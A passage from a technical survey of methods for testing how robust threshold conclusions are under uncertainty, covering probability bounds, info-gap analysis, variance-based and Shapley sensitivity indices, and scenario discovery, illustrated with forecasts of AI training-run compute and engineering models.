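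The paper's main example is a steel ball fired at a steel plate, where failure means the ball doesn't go through. The plate's thickness, the angle and the speed are independent and have known ranges, and the average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres. A standard inequality, which uses only the most that each input can change the hole's area, limits the probability of failure to 66.4%. The best possible limit from the same information is 43.7%. Using the full formula for the area reduces the limit to 37.9%, but this figure comes from a numerical search, and the true limit is higher if the search missed the worst case.

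Better information about an input doesn't always narrow such a bound. In the worst case for the steel plate, the thickness takes both of its extreme values while the speed and angle each take a single value. Reducing the maximum angle or the range of speeds would therefore leave the 37.9% bound unchanged. Suppose a forecast depends on two independent inputs, and the form of their effects on its logarithm is unknown. One can move the logarithm by up to 1.0 and the other by up to 0.5, and the threshold is 0.3 from the mean. The formula of Owhadi and colleagues limits the flip probability to 70%, and removing all uncertainty about the second input doesn't lower that limit.

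The method can require a lot of computation because the search often has many dimensions, as *Optimal Bounds on Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations in Model Certification* (2020) notes. New data may also help less than expected. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) reports that conclusions updated with new data can be robust if the starting distributions all belong to a simple family, such as normal distributions with a range of means and variances, but brittle if the analyst fixes only a limited number of features and leaves the rest of the distribution open.

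### Known distributions, unknown dependence

Sometimes an analyst trusts the distribution of each input but has no evidence about how the inputs vary together. For two conditions that must both hold, with probabilities a and b, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both hold) ≤ min(a, b)

The upper bound applies when the less likely condition holds only in cases where the other does too. The lower bound applies when the failures overlap as little as possible. Suppose a run passes a threshold only if the company gets enough chips, which has a probability of 80%, and the run lasts as long as planned, which has a probability of 75%. If the two conditions are independent, the probability of both is 60%. The Fréchet bounds are 55% and 75%, so "more likely than not" holds however the conditions depend on each other. If the analyst can also argue that getting the chips never makes a full-length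 run less likely, the lower bound rises to 60%.

The lower bound falls quickly as the number of conditions grows. For five conditions with a probability of 80% each, the bounds are 0 and 80%, which give very little information. For five at 95% each, the bounds are 75% and 95%. A later section applies the bounds to the two returns ratios in Tadepalli's model.

Similar reasoning works for inputs that add up or multiply. The previous section had a forecast of twice the threshold, made of two factors whose logarithms have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.36. About 16% of draws fell below the threshold when the errors were independent, and 20% did with a correlation of 0.5. Perfect correlation raises this to 24%, and other forms of dependence can raise it further. The forecast loses its full logarithmic margin of 0.69 only if the first logarithm is at least 0.29 below its central estimate or the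 second is at least 0.40 below. These events have probabilities of 31.4% and 13.1%, so the probability of falling below the threshold can't exceed about 45%, and no smaller limit holds for every form of dependence. An analyst who tests only correlations between 0 and 1 will miss the possibilities between 24% and 45%.

### Contamination

An analyst may mostly believe a complete set of input distributions but suspect that they leave something out. A contamination model gives weight 1 − w to the analyst's distribution and weight w to a second distribution, which can be any distribution at all. The second distribution may put anywhere from none to all of its probability above the threshold. If a share p of the simulated draws pass the threshold, the probability of passing it therefore lies between (1 − w)p and (1 − w)p + w, the form the limits take in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining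 the Class Probability Distributions* (2021). At w = 0.1, a share of 0.60 becomes a range of 0.54 to 0.64. The calculation needs no new runs of the model, and the interval is always w wide.

The weight w is hard to choose. In machine learning it can shrink as the number of training examples grows, but a forecaster of unprecedented events has no such count. One solution is to report the weight at which the conclusion is no longer assured. For a majority, that weight is 1 − 1/(2p), which is 2% when the share p is 51%, 17% when it is 60%, and 44% when it is 90%. Readers can compare that figure with their own doubts about the model.

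Small doubts about separate inputs add up quickly. If each of ten inputs has an independent 5% chance of coming from some other distribution, all ten follow their stated distributions in only 60% of cases. A conclusion that holds 60% of the time under the stated distributions could then hold anywhere from 36% to 76% of the time. This range is wider than it needs to be, because it assumes that a single faulty input can decide the result.

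Contamination also covers fewer mistakes than the phrase "any other distribution" suggests, because it allows for scenarios the analyst left out but not for scenarios the analyst wrongly included. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the model is equivalent to requiring every event to keep at least 1 − w of its original probability. If the simulation gives 20% to something impossible, the model still gives it a positive probability unless w is 100%. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes an alternative, the total variation class, which lets the probability of any event move up or down by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a share of 0.60 can range from 0.50 to 0.70.

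### Perturbed-law indices

A contaminating distribution can be absurd, and the analyst often has a more specific worry, such as that one input's mean is too high. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, shift the mean or variance of one input by a set amount and measure the effect on the probability of crossing a threshold. Many distributions have the new mean, so they choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. When the mean shifts, a normal distribution moves without changing shape, while a uniform distribution keeps its range but puts more probability towards one end.

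The analyst can reuse the existing draws, weighting each by the shifted input's new density divided by its old density. The new probability P′ is the weighted share of draws that cross the threshold. If P is the original probability, the index is P′/P − 1 when the probability rises and 1 − P/P′ when it falls. An index of 1 means the probability has doubled, and −1 means it has halved.

The table applies this to the two-factor forecast above, with independent errors. It gives the share of draws below the threshold after each change to a factor's logarithm, with the index in brackets. The original share is 16%.

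| Change | First factor (standard deviation 0.6) | Second factor (0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean half a standard deviation lower | 29% (0.78) | 23% (0.44) |
| Variance doubled | 23% (0.40) | 19% (0.18) |

For this forecast, a moderate error in the first factor's mean matters more than a serious underestimate of its variance. Lowering both means together raises the share to 38%, which the separate indices don't show.

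The analyst chooses the size of the shifts, and the result describes only those shifts. But if raising an input can only push the output towards the threshold, the results for the largest plausible shifts up and down bound the results for every smaller shift in that input's mean. Large shifts make reweighting unreliable, because a few draws receive most of the weight. With a normal input, 10,000 draws give about the precision of 7,800 unweighted draws after a shift of half a standard deviation, but only about that of 180 after a shift of two standard deviations.

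Lemaître and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent, as do most methods of this kind, according to Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*. If two inputs are correlated, reweighting the draws by one also changes the distribution of the other, so the index no longer isolates a single input. *Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles* (2017) extends the method to quantiles. For forecasts of dates, an analyst could use it to see how a shifted input changes the date by which 90% of draws have crossed a threshold.

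### Info-gap analysis

In info-gap analysis, the analyst supplies a best estimate of the inputs and a family of sets around it that grow with a number h, the horizon of uncertainty, usually without assigning probabilities. The robustness of a conclusion is the largest h at which the conclusion holds for all inputs in the set. *Application of information gap decision theory in practical energy problems* (2019) defines robustness for costs as the greatest uncertainty at which the maximum cost stays within a limit.

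Suppose each of the four inputs in the opening example could be too high by a fraction h. In the worst case, the forecast is multiplied by (1 − h)^4. The conclusion that the run is above 10^26 then has a robustness of 2.4% for the forecast of 1.1 × 10^26 and 16% for the forecast of 2 × 10^26, meaning that the conclusion holds as long as every error stays below that figure. The method doesn't estimate how likely the errors are to stay that small, and a robustness of 2.4% gives little assurance when ordinary errors are several times larger.

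Critics object that the answer depends on the starting estimate. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* identifies the robustness model as a simple case of Wald's maximin rule, a classical method that judges each option by its worst outcome, and argues that it is inherently local. The calculation works outwards from the estimate and stops at the first value that flips the conclusion, so it does not test values further away, where the truth may well lie if the estimate is poor. For example, the claim about a time horizon of 167 hours holds until the doubling time is 40% longer when the calculation starts from METR's trend since 2023, but it is already false when the calculation starts from the trend since 2019.

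*Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), a critic's web page, quotes Hayes and colleagues, who raise the same concern and add that the scaling of the errors is arbitrary. In the training example, treating the number of chips and their peak speed as exact raises the robustness from 2.4% to 4.7% without changing the forecast.

The robustness figure depends only on the nearest value that flips the conclusion, even though defenders can reply that h has no upper limit and the sets eventually include every possible value. Ben-Haim (2012), who developed the method, argues more persuasively that robust decisions are sometimes good probabilistic bets. If two forecasts have the same distribution of percentage errors, the one further above the threshold is at least as likely to pass, whatever that distribution is. The argument fails when the forecasts'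 errors differ in size. A forecast of twice the threshold with a typical error of a factor of three is less secure than a forecast of 1.3 times the threshold with a typical error of 10%.

The sets can also contain probability distributions instead of input values. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) uses such sets to decide how many animals to test, and shows that under mild conditions the info-gap choice has the lowest worst-case expected cost. The contamination model fits this scheme if w is the horizon of uncertainty. For a simulated share of 60%, the conclusion "more likely than not" then has a robustness of 17%. This figure depends on the starting distribution, so an analyst with two defensible distributions should calculate it for both.

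## Sampling experiments that show which inputs decide the answer

After choosing input distributions, an analyst can use the same Monte Carlo draws to estimate how often the result passes the threshold and to find which inputs determine whether it does. The standard tools come from global sensitivity analysis, which varies all inputs together. They work on any output, but they behave differently on a yes-or-no indicator than on a smooth quantity.

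### Flips that need two inputs to move

Changing one input at a time misses cases where the conclusion flips only if two inputs change, and these can be common. The earlier forecast of twice the threshold comes from multiplying two factors whose logarithms have independent errors, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.36. In about 35% of the draws that fall below the threshold, neither error would have been large enough on its own. Changing one input at a time can also show a flip that disappears when both inputs vary. In 4% of all draws, one factor is low enough to flip the conclusion by itself, but the other is high enough to keep the forecast above the threshold.

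In an extreme case, examining inputs one at a time reveals nothing about the answer. Suppose a conclusion holds if and only if two independent errors have the same sign, and each error is equally likely to be positive or negative. Learning the sign of one error leaves the probability of the conclusion at 50%, but learning both signs settles it.

### First-order and total indices

Let Y be the indicator output and p the probability that it equals 1, so that its variance is p(1 − p). If the analyst learns the exact value of one input, X, the probability of passing changes from p to P(pass | X). The first-order index measures how much that probability varies with X:

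S = Var[P(pass | X)] / (p(1 − p))

The sensitivity index of an input X is the expected share of the variance in the answer removed by learning X. An index of 0 means that learning X never changes the probability, and an index of 1 means that X alone determines the answer.

The total index is the share of variance that remains, on average, when the analyst knows every input except X:

T = 1 − Var[P(pass | all inputs except X)] / (p(1 − p))

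In the example of the two signs, both inputs have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

For an indicator, the total index of X can also be read as how often the answer flips when only X is replaced with a new random value in a random draw, divided by how often it flips when every input is replaced. The index is therefore a one-at-a-time test that starts from every draw instead of only from the centre.

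In *Variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis and the FORM α-factors*, Papaioannou and Straub (2021) use the first-order index to identify the input most worth measuring, and the total index to identify inputs the analyst can safely fix at a single value. An input with a total index near 0 can be fixed because it hardly ever changes the answer. Both uses assume that the inputs are independent.

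### The pick-freeze estimator

Calculating the first-order index directly would require fixing X, running the model on thousands of draws of the other inputs, and repeating this for thousands of values of X. The pick-freeze method avoids this nested loop by comparing pairs of runs. For a model with d inputs, it works as follows.

1. Draw two independent tables of inputs, A and B, with n rows each. Every row is a complete set of inputs. Run the model on all rows of both tables.
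2. For each input, build a mixed table that takes that input's column from A and all other columns from B. Run the model on it.
3. Compare the mixed table with A, row by row. The two runs share only the chosen input. If both pass in a share q of the rows, the first-order index is (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).
4. Compare the mixed table with B. Now the two runs differ only in the chosen input. If their answers differ in a share f of the rows, the total index is f / (2p(1 − p)).

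Step 3 works because the two runs are independent once the shared input X is known. Each passes with probability P(pass | X), so both pass with probability P(pass | X)². Averaging this over X and subtracting the square of the overall pass probability gives the variance in the definition.

The procedure takes n(d + 2) runs for n rows and d inputs. In a test with four inputs, Lemaître and colleagues used 100,000 rows, or 600,000 runs, and repeated the exercise 50 times to see how much the estimates varied. With more inputs, the same number of rows takes more runs. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give an example in which 99 inputs and a limit of 1,000 runs leave only 10 rows for each first-order index.

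### An example with an exact answer

Suppose the logarithm of a training run's size is the sum of two independent, normally distributed terms, one for spending and one for efficiency. Spending accounts for 85% of the variance and efficiency for 15%. The median forecast is exactly at the threshold, so p is 0.5.

Consider two runs with the same spending and independently drawn efficiency, as in step 3. The logarithms of their sizes have a correlation of 0.85, the share of variance they have in common. Two normal variables with correlation ρ are both above their medians with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Subtracting p² = 1/4 and dividing by p(1 − p) = 1/4 gives

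S = (2/π) · arcsin(variance share)

| | Share of variance in the logarithm | First-order index of the indicator | Total index of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The first-order indices add up to only 0.74, and the remaining 0.26 comes from interaction between the inputs. The model just adds its two terms, so the interaction comes entirely from the threshold. An error in efficiency changes the answer only when spending has brought the run close to the threshold.

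Redrawing both inputs flips the answer half the time. Redrawing spending alone flips it in 45% of cases, and redrawing efficiency alone in 18%. An analyst who looked only at the forecast's variance might judge efficiency unimportant and fix it at its central value. The simplified model would then give the wrong answer in 13% of draws. With 10,000 rows, or 40,000 runs, the pick-freeze estimates of these four indices have standard errors of about 0.01.

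### When passing is rare

Moving the threshold away from the median changes all four indices, even though the model and its input distributions stay the same. The next table applies Papaioannou and Straub's general formula to the same example.

| Share of draws that pass | First-order, spending | First-order, efficiency | Total, spending | Total, efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
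| 10% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.003 | nearly 1 | 0.66 |

First-order indices shrink towards zero because a rare pass usually requires favourable values of several inputs. At the 0.1% threshold, even when spending is three standard deviations above its central value, which happens in about one draw in 740, the chance of passing is only 20%, because efficiency has to be high as well. For most other values of spending the chance is close to zero, so learning its value removes only a third of the variance. Total indices rise for the same reason. Papaioannou and Straub report a more extreme case, in which an input accounts for 90% of the variance of the underlying quantity and failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The input's first-order index is 0.31 and its total index is almost 1.

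A small first-order index is therefore weak evidence that an input is unimportant. In this example the ranking of the inputs never changes, and Papaioannou and Straub prove that this holds for any sum of independent normal inputs. The indices are the same whether passing or failing is the rare outcome. When the forecast is twice the threshold, 16% of draws fall below the threshold. In that case, the factor with the smaller standard deviation accounts for 26% of the variance and has a first-order index of 0.13, but its total index is 0.52.

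A conclusion that depends on several conditions is harder to analyze, because it can flip in more than one way. Papaioannou and Straub (2024) extend their formulas to this case in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*.

### Sampling rare passes

Rarity also makes the indices hard to estimate. If passing has a probability of 0.1%, a table of 10,000 rows contains about ten passes, far too few to compare. Even estimating the probability of passing, p, with an error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, according to a rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026). That is 100,000 runs when p is 0.1% and 10 million when p is 1 in 100,000.

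Engineers have two main ways to reduce the number of model runs. In importance sampling, the analyst draws inputs from a different distribution, centred nearer to the threshold, and weights each draw to correct for the change. A natural centre is the nearest point where the conclusion flips, as found by the first-order reliability method. Subset simulation approaches the threshold in stages. The analyst first sets an easier threshold that perhaps a tenth of the draws pass, generates new draws from those that passed, then raises the threshold and repeats the process. If a tenth of the draws pass at each of five stages, the method can estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 with far fewer than 10 million runs.

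The passing draws from such a search also contain what is needed for the sensitivity indices. Let f(x) be the density of an input in all draws and f(x | pass) its density among the passing ones. By Bayes' rule, their ratio is P(pass | x)/p, so the first-order index becomes

S = p/(1 − p) · Var[f(x | pass) / f(x)]

An input has an index of zero if its distribution is the same among the passing draws as among all draws. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) estimates indices this way with almost no extra computation once the passing draws exist. The method works for first-order indices with any number of inputs. Total indices are harder because they require the joint density of all the inputs but one, which the method can estimate well only when there are few inputs.

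### Whether it passes, and what happens beyond

*Efficient variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2024) warns that a sensitivity analysis of the original output can misjudge which inputs matter for the probability of failure, especially if failures occur in several separate regions. Raguet and Marrel distinguish two kinds of analysis that focus on the critical region. Target sensitivity analysis measures how the inputs, over their whole range, affect whether the output enters that region. Conditional sensitivity analysis looks only at the draws inside the region and measures what drives the differences among them.

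Target and conditional sensitivity analysis can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a very large training run goes ahead only if a company's funding continues, and efficiency then determines how far the run exceeds the threshold. Funding may almost completely decide whether the run passes. Among the runs that pass, funding has always continued, so it explains none of their variation, and efficiency may explain most of it. A regulator needs the target analysis to learn whether a law will apply and the conditional analysis to learn how large the regulated models will be. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019), in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, argue that studying only whether a rare event occurs may not be enough to understand it, and they use subset simulation to estimate two complementary measures together.

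### Keeping the near misses

Raguet and Marrel favour measures of statistical dependence for this work, and one of the most common is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It tests whether draws with similar values of an input also tend to have similar outputs. For every pair of draws, the analyst computes one similarity score for the input and another for the output. Each score is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart. The analyst then centres the scores so that their averages are zero, multiplies the two scores for each pair, and averages the products over all pairs.

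With suitable similarity functions, the true HSIC is zero only if the input and the output are independent, so it detects relationships that a correlation coefficient would miss, such as an output that is highest for middle values of an input. The same set of draws works for every input, and a statistical test shows whether an apparent dependence could be due to chance. However, the usual normalised indices don't add up to 1, and they can't detect a pure interaction. In the example of the two signs, each input alone is independent of the answer, so both have an HSIC of zero.

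Target HSIC could use the indicator as its output, but then a draw that misses the threshold by a hair counts the same as one that misses by a mile. Jaber, Chabridon and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*, use a smoothed indicator:

weight = exp(−D / (0.2 · σ))

D is the distance from the output to the critical region, and σ is the standard deviation of the output. Draws inside the region have a weight of 1. A draw that misses by a tenth of a standard deviation has a weight of 0.61, and one that misses by half a standard deviation has a weight of 0.08. Near misses therefore supply information when few draws fall inside the region. Counting them changes the question slightly, since under a legal threshold a near miss is the same as any other miss. The factor of 0.2 is a convention, and the weights also depend on whether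 the analyst measures the output in operations or in the logarithm of operations.

Jaber and colleagues applied these methods to steam generators in nuclear power plants, where iron oxide deposits gradually clog the holes in the plates that support the tubes. Their simulation, developed by the French electricity company EDF, has seven uncertain inputs and takes about five hours per run. They simulated a 50-year operating life 1,000 times, which took about a week on a computer cluster. Pick-freeze with 1,000 rows would have needed 9,000 runs. Instead, they fitted a fast approximation to the 1,000 runs and calculated ordinary variance-based indices from that.

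In the ordinary indices, three inputs accounted for most of the variance: the diameter of the oxide particles, their initial concentration and a calibration parameter. Interactions were negligible. In the target analysis, with a threshold of 70% clogging, the porosity of the clogging deposits became the most influential input. It remained so in the conditional analysis, where particle diameter became negligible. Porosity had also gained importance in the ordinary indices late in the simulated life, when the water was more alkaline, so part of the change may come from timing rather than the threshold. Early in the simulated life, no run was near 70% clogging, and the target index was close to zero for every input. These low values reflected missing data, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that no input mattered.

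### Correlated inputs

All the variance shares above assume independent inputs. If spending and efficiency in the exact example instead have a correlation of 0.5, with the threshold still at the median, the first-order indices become 0.74 and 0.36, which add up to more than 1. The total indices become 0.64 and 0.26, each smaller than the corresponding first-order index, although a total effect should include the input's effect on its own. This happens because knowing spending now also gives information about efficiency, and the first-order indices count that shared information twice while the total indices leave it out.

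Shapley effects solve this with a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and a group's worth is the share of variance that knowing all its inputs would remove. An input's Shapley effect is the average amount it adds to the group's worth when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could join. Il Idrissi and colleagues adapted the effects to thresholds by using the variance of the indicator. These target Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1, even when inputs are correlated.

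Two inputs can be added in only two orders. An input contributes its first-order index when added first and its total index when added second, so its Shapley effect is the average of the two. The effects of spending and efficiency are 0.78 and 0.22 when the inputs are independent, and 0.69 and 0.31 with the correlation of 0.5. Efficiency's share is larger with the correlation because efficiency then provides some of the same information as spending.

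The effects don't show how much of an input's share comes from interaction and how much from correlation. Monteiro and colleagues also note that an input with no effect on the output can receive a positive share. For example, if a company's public announcements are correlated with its spending, the announcements would receive a share even if the forecasting formula never used them.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation, because each extra input doubles the number of groups. Ten inputs already form 1,024 groups, including the empty one. An analyst can sample some of the orders at random instead of going through all of them. Il Idrissi and colleagues proposed estimators based on plain Monte Carlo draws and on nearest neighbours, but *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) found that such estimators become noisier as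 the event becomes rarer, and used importance sampling instead. For more than ten inputs, Monteiro and colleagues estimate the indices from passing draws alone, using the density ratio above for whole groups of inputs. They say the main limitation is that the quality of those density estimates is unknown.

### One set of draws for every input

Gamboa and colleagues estimate first-order indices with far fewer model runs than pick-freeze by pairing draws differently. They sort all the draws by the value of one input and pair each draw with the next in the list. Paired draws have nearly the same value of that input but unrelated values of the others, so they can replace the pairs that pick-freeze creates with extra runs. To study another input, the analyst sorts the same draws again by that input.

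Both methods were tested on a standard function with six inputs, using 700 runs each, and the test was repeated 500 times. For the most important input, the typical error in the index was about 0.03 with sorting and 0.10 with pick-freeze. The sorting estimates converge to the right values for any bounded output, including an indicator. However, the formula for their error bars assumes a smooth model, and an indicator jumps at the threshold, so an analyst would have to check the precision another way, such as by repeating the calculation with new draws. The sorting method as presented also gives no total indices, so it doesn't show whether an input with a small index matters through interactions.

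Analysts can also save runs by fitting an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and sampling from that instead. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tested this on a ten-input model of metal strength. Sensitivity indices from an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs matched those from two million runs of the model itself. That model's output was smooth, whereas a yes-or-no answer jumps at the threshold, so analysts should fit the emulator to the underlying quantity and apply the threshold afterwards. They should expect most of the mistakes to fall close to the threshold.

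### Measures that compare whole distributions

Borgonovo's delta and PAWN measure sensitivity using the output's whole distribution rather than only its variance. Delta compares the output's probability density before and after the analyst learns an input's value. It is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the input's possible values, and lies between 0 and 1. PAWN, named after its developers Pianosi and Wagener, compares cumulative distributions. It takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves for each value of the input, and analysts usually summarise these gaps by their median or maximum.

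Delta can be used with correlated inputs, and it stays the same when the analyst takes the logarithm of the output, a step that can change variance-based indices considerably. The choice of measure can also change the ranking of inputs. In Francom and Nachtsheim's model, the input that ranked second on the variance-based indices ranked third on delta.

Both measures, when applied to a whole forecast, can give a high score to an input that changes the distribution far from the threshold and has no effect on the yes-or-no answer. When applied to the indicator, delta simplifies to the average absolute change in the probability of passing when the analyst learns the input. In the exact example, learning the value of spending changes that probability by an average of 37 percentage points, from 50% to about 13% or 87%, and learning the value of efficiency changes it by an average of 13 points.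 These figures are easier to explain to a decision-maker than shares of variance, but like the first-order index, they describe one input at a time and would be zero in the example of the two signs.

Pick-freeze is practical for the many AI forecasts that consist of a few equations, which a laptop can run millions of times. It gives both the value of learning an input and the input's part in interactions. Methods that need only one set of draws are more useful for slow simulations, or when a forecaster has published the draws but not the model. None of the methods in the table shows the input values at which the answer changes, so finding those values is left to methods that map regions of inputs.

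| Method | Question it answers | Correlated inputs allowed? | Cost for d inputs | Behaviour near a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | Does a single change from the centre flip the answer? | No | About 2d + 1 runs | Misses flips that need several inputs |
| First-order index, pick-freeze | How much doubt would learning this input remove? | No | n(d + 1) runs | Shrinks towards 0 when passing is rare |
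| Total index, pick-freeze | Can the analyst fix this input? | No | n(d + 2) runs, including first-order indices | Includes interactions; rises when passing is rare |
| First-order index, sorted draws | As for the first-order index | Not as shares of variance | n runs | Converges, but the usual error bars don't apply |
| Target HSIC | Does passing depend on this input? | Yes, but an input can score through its correlations | n runs | Can keep near misses; blind to pure interactions |
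| Conditional HSIC | What drives differences among passing draws? | Yes, with the same caution | n runs | Unreliable when few draws come close |
| Target Shapley effects | What share of the variance belongs to this input? | Yes | Up to 2^d groups of inputs, or a sample of orders | Sum to 1; mix interaction with correlation |
| Delta and PAWN | How much does learning this input change the distribution? | Delta: yes; PAWN: needs care | Often many runs, or an emulator | Ignore the threshold unless applied to the indicator |
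| Importance sampling and subset simulation | How likely is a rare pass, and which draws produce it? | Yes | Far fewer than 100/p runs if well designed | Supply passing draws for the other methods |

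## Sampling experiments that show where the answer flips

In *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) call the search for input values that reverse a conclusion "factor mapping". The analyst runs the model on draws in which every input varies, then traces the outputs that pass the threshold back to the inputs that produced them. A break-even value does this for one input while the others stay fixed.

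### Comparing the draws that pass with those that fail

The oldest method is regional sensitivity analysis, or Monte Carlo filtering, which Raguet and Marrel trace to 1980 work in environmental science by Spear and Hornberger. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) recommends it especially for yes-or-no and threshold-based outputs. The analyst runs an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, separates the draws that pass from those that fail, and plots the cumulative distribution of each input's values in each group. For each input, the largest vertical gap between the two curves is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if a single cutoff value of the input separates the groups completely.

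In the earlier example of spending and efficiency, with the median forecast at the threshold, spending is below its median in 87% of the failing draws and 13% of the passing ones, so its distance is 0.75. For efficiency, the figures are 63% and 37%, and the distance is 0.25. The curves also show which values of an input favour a pass. For example, if the curve for the passing draws is steepest at both ends of the input's range, very low and very high values favour a pass and middling ones don't.

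The method can miss an input that acts only through interaction, as in the earlier example of the two signs. Saltelli and colleagues tested a version in which the conclusion holds when the product of two normally distributed inputs is above 0. In 1,000 draws, they found distances of 0.049 and 0.036 for the two inputs. With about 500 draws in each group, chance alone produces a distance above 0.086 in 5% of cases, so neither input appears to matter. The rule is visible in a scatterplot of the passing draws, where the points fill two opposite quarters and the inputs have a correlation of 0.59.

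When Saltelli and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to 1, both distances rose to about 0.17, because values near zero rarely give a product above 1. An input can therefore seem irrelevant at one threshold and important at another.

A large distance is good evidence that an input matters, but a small one doesn't show that the input can be ignored. Checking correlations among the passing draws can reveal interactions between pairs of inputs, but not among larger groups. For example, if the conclusion depends on whether the product of three inputs is positive, every pair is uncorrelated among the passing draws. Saltelli and colleagues warn that in models with more than 20 inputs, often little more than 5% of draws pass, which leaves few to compare.

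### Letting the output region vary

Regional sensitivity analysis requires a threshold chosen in advance. In *Maximizing Regional Sensitivity Analysis indices to find sensitive model behaviors*, Roux, Loisel and Buis (2024) instead start with each input and search for the region of outputs whose occurrence it best explains, as measured by its first-order index.

In one of their examples, the output takes its sign from one input and its size from another. The input that sets the size has a first-order index of 0 for the output itself, because positive and negative outputs cancel on average. The same input has an index of 1 for whether the output is within a given distance of zero, because it alone determines that.

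They also ran a model of decomposing crop residues 5,000 times with ten uncertain inputs. Two inputs scored 0.85 and 0.87, and the other eight scored 0.09 or less. One determined whether microbial biomass rose or fell at the start, and the other determined whether it stayed high or low, particularly at the end.

Such a search can also find patterns in noise. In another test, Roux and colleagues included an input that only added small disturbances to the output. It scored 0.33 when they built the regions from 2,000 small pieces, but only 0.09 with 500 larger ones. The search is of little use for a legal threshold, because the threshold already fixes the region. It suits forecasts of whole trajectories better, because an analyst may not know in advance whether an input affects how soon a capability arrives or how far it eventually goes.

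### Describing the passing draws with a box

Scenario discovery looks for simple rules that describe the passing draws, such as "chip supply above this level and power supply above that one". The most common algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), introduced by Friedman and Fisher. It starts with a box that contains every draw. At each step it cuts a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the remaining draws, from the low or high end of one input, choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of passing draws in the box. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015) describes the two settings that control this process, the size of each slice and the smallest share of draws a box may contain.

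This produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst chooses one. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) lists three criteria. Coverage is the share of all passing draws that are inside the box, and density is the share of draws inside the box that pass. Interpretability depends on how many inputs the box restricts, since a rule about two inputs is easier to understand than one about seven.

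Suppose a training run goes ahead only if chip supply is above the bottom 40% of its range and power supply is above the bottom 30%. If the two supplies are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, 42% of draws pass. Each cut from the low end of either input removes mostly failures. After ten cuts to chip supply and seven to power supply, the box has a density of 100% and a coverage of 99.5%, and its edges almost match the true limits.

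Boxes work less well when one input can make up for another. In an example from Saltelli and colleagues, two inputs are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a draw passes if their sum is above 1. Half the draws pass, and they fill a triangle above a diagonal line. No box with sides parallel to the axes can match that triangle, so the analyst has to trade coverage for density.

| Box: both inputs above | Density | Coverage |
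|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 94% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

Adding more boxes raises coverage slowly. With a density of 100%, three boxes can cover 75% of the passing draws and seven can cover 87.5%. Coverage is much lower with more inputs. If ten inputs must add up to more than 5, the largest box without any failures covers only 0.2% of the passing draws. A reader might also mistake the edge of a box for a requirement. In the two-input example, the box contains draws with both inputs above 0.5, but a draw with values of 0.2 and 0.9 also passes.

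Diagonal boundaries are normal in forecasts of training compute, because these forecasts multiply their inputs and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The simplest solution is to give the algorithm that sum as an extra input, so that a single cut finds the boundary. Another is logistic regression, which fits a straight boundary directly. Its assumption that the boundary is straight, which *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* lists as a weakness, is correct for a forecast that multiplies its inputs once the analyst takes logarithms.

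PRIM can also fail because it evaluates only one cut at a time. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, warn that such a search can stop at a local optimum or wander on a plateau. The rule that two inputs must have the same sign creates a plateau. Cutting a slice from either end of either input still leaves half the remaining draws passing, so chance alone decides the first cuts.

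The main alternative to PRIM is a classification tree, which repeatedly splits the draws in two at a value of one input. A tree can describe several separate passing regions, but its splits may change with a new set of draws. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that trees often achieve better coverage and density than PRIM, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. With either method, the analyst should calculate coverage and density on fresh draws, because rules usually score better on the sample they were fitted to.

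### Spending new runs near the boundary

If each run takes hours, an analyst doesn't have time for thousands of draws. Most of them would be far from the flip boundary and add little information about where it is. When only one input varies and the answer flips once, ten evenly spaced runs locate the flip to within an eleventh of the input's range, while ten runs that each halve the remaining interval locate it to within a thousandth.

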